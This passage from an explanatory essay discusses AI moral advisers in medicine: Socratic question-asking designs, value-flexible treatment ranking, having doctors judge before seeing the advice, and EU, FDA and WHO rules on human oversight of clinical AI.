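If a nurse can answer within minutes, their case for an AMA rests mainly on saving her time. If nobody can answer until morning, an adviser would have nobody to advise, so the choice is between a fixed rule and an AMA. The hospital could make the AMA less dangerous by letting it decide only about tablets that are safe to miss for a night. A missed heart drug would always set off an alarm. But this would also make the AMA less useful, because a fixed rule of waiting until morning would do little harm for those tablets.

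### Advisers that ask questions

Some designers accept the objections to moral machines and try to build something that avoids them. Lara and Deckers start by criticizing earlier proposals for moral advisers. In one, users rank their values and the machine identifies which action fits the ranking. In another, users choose a version of the adviser made by experts they respect, so a Catholic could use one designed by Catholic ethicists. Lara and Deckers object that after the initial choice, users would do little except accept or reject advice. They would not need to understand how the advice followed from their values, and would have no reason to question those values. If the machine broke down, they might judge little better than before they had it.

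Their alternative follows the example of Socrates, who questioned other people's answers instead of supplying his own. The user proposes a solution, the machine looks for weaknesses in it, and the user makes the final decision. The machine checks whether the user has the facts right, uses moral terms clearly, argues consistently and has noticed her own biases. In the withdrawal case, a doctor might write that the team should stop because the woman "has no quality of life". The machine could ask what the doctor means by quality of life, whether the woman would have agreed, and how the doctor knows.

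Programs of this kind existed well before language models. One was about Dax Cowart, who was badly burned in an accident and insisted on his right to stop the treatment doctors were imposing on him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and the people who treated him. From time to time it prompted the user to decide whether to grant his request, then presented information or a point of view that might change the answer. Its designers had to record this material in advance, so it could teach only Cowart's case, whereas a language model could generate questions about any patient.

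Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* turns the idea into SocrAI, a proposed conversational program that would continuously question its user. After ChatGPT had become famous, Nautilus reported that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara.

A machine that only asks questions still influences the answer. The doctor is more likely to think about the son's inheritance if the machine asks about it, and somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards any moral theory, but they also want the machine to check whether a judgement is ethically plausible. Volkman and Gabriels point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that this check brings in its own moral content. A Socratic adviser can therefore be less directive than METHAD without being neutral.

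Landes and colleagues support the Socratic design, but they think the way people treat an adviser matters as much as its wording. They contrast *authority machines*, which give advice for people to follow, with *inspiration machines*, which help people reach their own view. Asking questions doesn't guarantee inspiration, since "Are you sure you want to stop treatment?" may sound like an order to a nervous junior doctor. A statement can also inspire, as when the doctor treats "Stopping would respect the woman's wishes" as a claim to examine.

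In another version of Landes and colleagues' story, the biologist laughs off the joke about her statistics, but she has good reason to check them when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. An adviser likewise needs enough credibility for doctors to consider its advice, but not so much that they simply obey. That may be hard to achieve, because a record of good advice earns doctors' attention but also gives them a reason to stop checking.

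Another reason against obeying an artificial moral adviser does not depend on the individual doctor's skill. The philosopher Fileva argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgement, and that those who always defer are free-riding on everyone else's thinking. If every doctor on a ward defers to the same adviser, nobody is left to notice its mistakes.

This suggests that researchers could test any adviser meant to improve its users by taking it away and giving those users an unfamiliar case. *Limitations of Computational Morality* reports a related warning from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that AI can more easily help people act as if they were more intelligent than help them become so. A junior doctor might ask excellent questions while the adviser suggests them, but she would have to keep asking them a month after losing it to show that she had learned something.

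### Ranking treatments by the patient's values

Advisers that question the doctor do nothing about values hidden in ordinary medical software. Rosalind McDougall discusses one example, Watson for Oncology, in *Computer knows best?* (2019). A recommendation about cancer treatment depends partly on how much a longer life matters compared with a more comfortable one. If the software uses a fixed, undisclosed balance between the two, McDougall argues, medicine risks returning to the days when doctors decided what was good for patients. She wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's values and goals.

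Suppose a program compares two options for a woman with advanced cancer (the numbers are an illustration):

| | Chemotherapy | Palliative care |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 6 months | 4 months |
| Quality of life, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The program scores survival as a fraction of six months and combines it with quality of life. If the patient gives the two equal weight, chemotherapy scores slightly higher, 0.75 to 0.73. If she gives survival only a third of the weight, palliative care scores higher, 0.76 to 0.67. A program with a fixed weight would give both kinds of patient the same recommendation, and neither would know that the recommendation depended on a value judgement.

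The program's recommendation is only advice, so the doctor and patient can choose something else. But they can correct for the program's values only if they know what those values are.

Adjustable weights don't solve the whole problem. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a patient, Alice, who prefers a longer life to a comfortable one because she hopes to see her granddaughter born. If the birth is eight months away and chemotherapy would give her about six months, she may prefer to be comfortable. A program given only her preference for a longer life would recommend chemotherapy. Her doctor could catch the mistake if the program gave its reasons, or if he asked her why she wanted to live longer.

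Stroud and Sharp suggest that conversational agents could gather people's stories and clarify patients' values for a clinical ethicist. But they doubt whether a note-taking program would capture subtle agreements and disagreements in a discussion about the goals of care. Such a program might miss a remark like Alice's about hoping to see her granddaughter.

McDougall argues for a kind of design but doesn't test it. METHAD has a feature of this kind, a slider for weighing a longer life against a better one, but its designers' tests don't show whether the slider leads to treatment that suits patients better.

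### Judging before looking

A simpler safeguard is to have doctors write down their own judgement before they see the machine's. This works with any adviser and needs no new technology. It also gives doctors practice and gives the hospital a record of their unaided judgement over the years, which would help it detect deskilling.

Suppose a doctor and an adviser each get 80% of clear yes-or-no questions right, and make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, both would be right in 64, both would be wrong in 4, and they would disagree in 32. If the doctor saw the adviser's answer first and always accepted it, she would make 20 mistakes. If she judged first and discussed every disagreement with a colleague, they could prevent all mistakes except in the 4 cases where she and the adviser were both wrong.

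The doctor and the machine would share more mistakes if they had learned from similar sources. Having the doctor judge first doesn't protect against these mistakes, and it may even make them harder to spot, as the "false confirmation" errors reported in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* suggest. A hospital could respond by having a colleague review a few of the cases where the two agreed.

Rosbach and colleagues' experiment came close to testing this safeguard, because the pathology staff judged every image alone before seeing the AI's estimate. But nobody saw the estimate first, so the experiment can't show whether judging alone first reduced mistakes. The two-week gap between the rounds also makes it a poor model of a doctor who writes down her view and looks at the screen a minute later.

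The safeguard works only if doctors take it seriously. On a busy ward, they may write "continue" in every box to reach the next screen. The safeguard also doesn't help with an AMA, which acts without waiting for anyone's judgement.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risk of their use. High-risk uses include the triage of emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to disregard or reverse an output or stop the system.

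These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The Act doesn't require a person to make each decision, so it wouldn't necessarily rule out an AMA. A hospital might satisfy the duty of oversight if a nurse could review the home-care machine's decisions and switch it off. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, however, argues that human control must be more than technical oversight of outputs, and that clinicians need room to deliberate with their patients.

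A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues guidance on how it interprets the exemption. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. An AMA wouldn't qualify, because it acts without a professional. A moral adviser might, but it is unclear what reviewing the basis would mean for moral advice. A doctor can look up the trial behind a recommended dose, but she can look up why a program gave a patient's wishes more weight than two months of life only if somebody has written down an argument for it.

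In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the World Health Organization says people should remain in control of medical decisions. This is closest to the position that machines may only advise, but the guidance is advice to governments and developers, not law.

None of these texts has a separate category for machines that make moral judgements. But the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to consider risks to fundamental rights, which might lead a regulator to ask how the home-care machine responds to a patient's refusal. If the regulator doesn't ask, it could approve the machine after checking that it reminds patients on time and that a nurse can switch it off, without finding out how much weight it gives to patients' wishes.
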